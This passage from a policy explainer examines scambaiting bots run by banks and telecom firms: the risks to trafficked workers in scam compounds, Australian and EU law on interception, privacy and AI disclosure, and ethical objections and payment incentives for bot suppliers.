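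The effect on forced workers also depends on how the bosses choose whom to punish. OHCHR describes morning assemblies at which bosses tortured low-performing teams in front of the others. If they always punish the worst team, bots that slow every team equally won't change how many people suffer. If they punish any team that misses a fixed target, the same bots could cause every team to miss it and be punished.

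Bosses may also make workers recover the time lost to bots. *Inside the compounds of Asia's $10 billion scam industry* (Wu, 2025) describes trafficked staff who work 16 hours a day. Making up for a 6% loss would add about an hour a day.

A single long conversation could be riskier than these averages suggest. A good bot seems about to pay, so a supervisor who reads the chat may expect money and blame the worker when none arrives. If the bank quickly freezes an account whose details the worker gave the bot, the supervisor may blame the worker for that too. Both risks are plausible, but there is no direct evidence of either.

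### The case for baiting these workers anyway

Every effective protection against scams, whether a bank stopping a payment or a person hanging up, makes it harder for forced workers to meet their targets. Few people would conclude that banks should let payments through to spare a worker a beating, since the money would reward the people who give the beatings. But unlike a blocked payment, a bot deliberately gives the worker false hope and uses up the worker's time.

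Scam victims suffer too. Of the 58 American victims interviewed for the investigation in Fortune, several had contemplated suicide and two had attempted it. If an hour with a bot prevents such suffering, it may be worth some risk to the worker. But both the benefit and the harm are uncertain, because a few minutes with a bot will seldom save a victim or cause a worker to miss a quota.

Gathering intelligence on scams is easier to justify, because it can help to expose the compound. The same investigation used leaked documents and wallet addresses to trace the theft of $800,000 from a widower to a compound in Myanmar. Bots can collect wallet addresses, but not leaked documents. Human baiters who let scammers connect to their computers often record the scammers' internet addresses. One baiter told Alsyefi and colleagues that background noise had helped to locate a group of scammers close to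 the baiter's own neighbourhood in London.

Exposing a compound doesn't necessarily free its workers or end the scams. Local authorities destroyed much of the one in Myanmar, but many of its operations moved elsewhere. The Associated Press' *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) reports that satellite images show at least 25 new compounds that have appeared deep inside Myanmar since a crackdown in late 2025.

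In Cambodia, a crackdown in 2026 released tens of thousands of workers. Many had no money to get home, and hundreds remain stranded, according to Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP's report on stranded workers after Cambodia's crackdown* (2026). Li Ling of the Eos Collective, a group that investigates trafficking, says the government generally treats these people as offenders and has not adequately screened them for trafficking. Cambodia's information minister says the government screens everyone, but gave no evidence. A company that helps locate a compound could therefore also inform an anti-trafficking organization, so that someone is ready to help the workers.

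A bot's operator can reduce the risk to workers in other ways. The bot can end the conversation once it has the account details, as some researchers' bots do. Software can also look for pleas for help and alert a person. The bot should not simply offer sympathy, because supervisors watch the chats and scam operators punish workers for contacting outsiders.

### What the law allows

Australia's Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act 1979 generally prohibits listening to or recording a call as it passes over a network without the caller's knowledge. The Act makes exceptions for what a telecom firm's staff reasonably need to do to run the network. The *Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Amendment (2021 Measures No. 1) Regulations 2021* extended these exceptions to identifying and blocking malicious texts. iTnews' *Telcos get new powers to block malicious SMS scams at scale*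 explains that firms can do this as part of normally operating their service. The amendment does not cover conversations with diverted callers.

The industry code is broader. According to Information Age, it requires telecom firms to make their best efforts to "identify, trace, block and otherwise disrupt" scam calls. Diverting calls to a bot fits "otherwise disrupt", but an industry code can't override the Act.

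Forwarding a call involves no listening, so the harder legal question is what the bot does next. The company can argue that it is now a party to the call and therefore intercepts nothing. The counterargument is that the caller was trying to reach the customer, who never agreed to let a bot answer. Decoy numbers are simpler because the company controls the number that the scammer chose to dial.

State laws on recording differ. In Victoria, people may generally record private conversations they take part in. New South Wales generally requires the consent of all the main parties, but one party's consent can be enough if the recording is reasonably necessary to protect that party's lawful interests. A bank could plausibly argue that this exception covers a conversation with a scammer. The argument is weaker for a call from a clinic, and these laws do not specify whether software can be a party.

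A transcript is also subject to the Privacy Act if it identifies someone. The Act requires firms to collect personal information by lawful and fair means, and generally to get consent before they collect health information. An exception for suspected unlawful activity may cover a scammer's account number, but it is unlikely to cover a patient's test results. A firm should therefore delete the recording as soon as it recognizes that a caller is innocent, keeping only what it needs to correct the mistake.

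From 10 December 2026, firms must also describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. *The 10 December Automated Decisions Deadline*, a guide by the phone company VocPhone, explains that the rule covers decisions that use information about an identifiable person and could matter to that person, for example by affecting access to money or a service. An automatic freeze on a bank account would probably count. Diverting a call might count if the call came from a hospital, but not if the diversion caused only inconvenience. The policy only has to describe the kinds of decisions made, so customers won't learn from it that a particular call went to a bot.

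Australian consumer law prohibits misleading conduct in trade, which could apply to a bot that passes for a person. A scammer is unlikely to sue, but a business that relied on a bot's false promise might. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is more specific, requiring companies to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The article exempts systems that the law authorizes to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, subject to safeguards for other people's rights. A European telecom firm would therefore probably need a law that authorizes its scambaiting bots and a reliable way to release innocent callers.

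### From hobbyists to institutions

Supporters of scambaiting, including Chen and colleagues, usually point to the vulnerable people it may protect. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Ethical Scambaiting* adds that baiters have sometimes helped the police make arrests. Some baiters see no moral problem because the people they deceive are thieves, but that argument fails if the scammer is working under threat of torture.

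*Scambaiting*, by the scam victims' support group SCARS, argues that harming a scammer doesn't justify dishonesty and that baiters sink to the scammers' level. The group also warns that victims who take up baiting may find it harder to recover because they remain exposed to scams. The Next Web's *'Scambaiting' is racist and dangerous, so let's stop celebrating it* accepts that some baiters collect bank details to report them, but says others have less benevolent motives.

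Some of these objections are weaker when a bank or telecom firm uses a bot. The bot spares traumatized victims any contact with scammers, and the company has no reason to humiliate anyone for an audience. Racial bias could still occur if the software learned to treat certain accents as signs of a scam. The bot would then take longer to release innocent callers with those accents, or never release them. The company could test for this by comparing how often the bot releases innocent callers with different accents.

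Some objections to scambaiting are stronger when companies do it. A faulty filter can divert thousands of calls, whereas a hobbyist who baits the wrong person wastes one person's evening. A bank can also freeze an account that a hobbyist could only report. Siadati and colleagues cite earlier recommendations that scambaiters set clear boundaries, avoid entrapment, protect privacy and be open about their methods. A bot that answers a scammer's call doesn't tempt anyone into a scam, but one that approaches a suspect in a chat group and offers to invest comes closer to doing so. A company can't be fully open without revealing its decoy numbers, but it could publish how many innocent callers its bots answered and how many accounts it froze by mistake.

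If a bank or telecom firm pays for the bots by the hours of time they waste, the supplier gains by keeping everyone talking, including innocent callers and scam workers who have already given up an account number. Paying for confirmed mule accounts instead, and deducting money for mistakes, would give the supplier a reason to end those calls.
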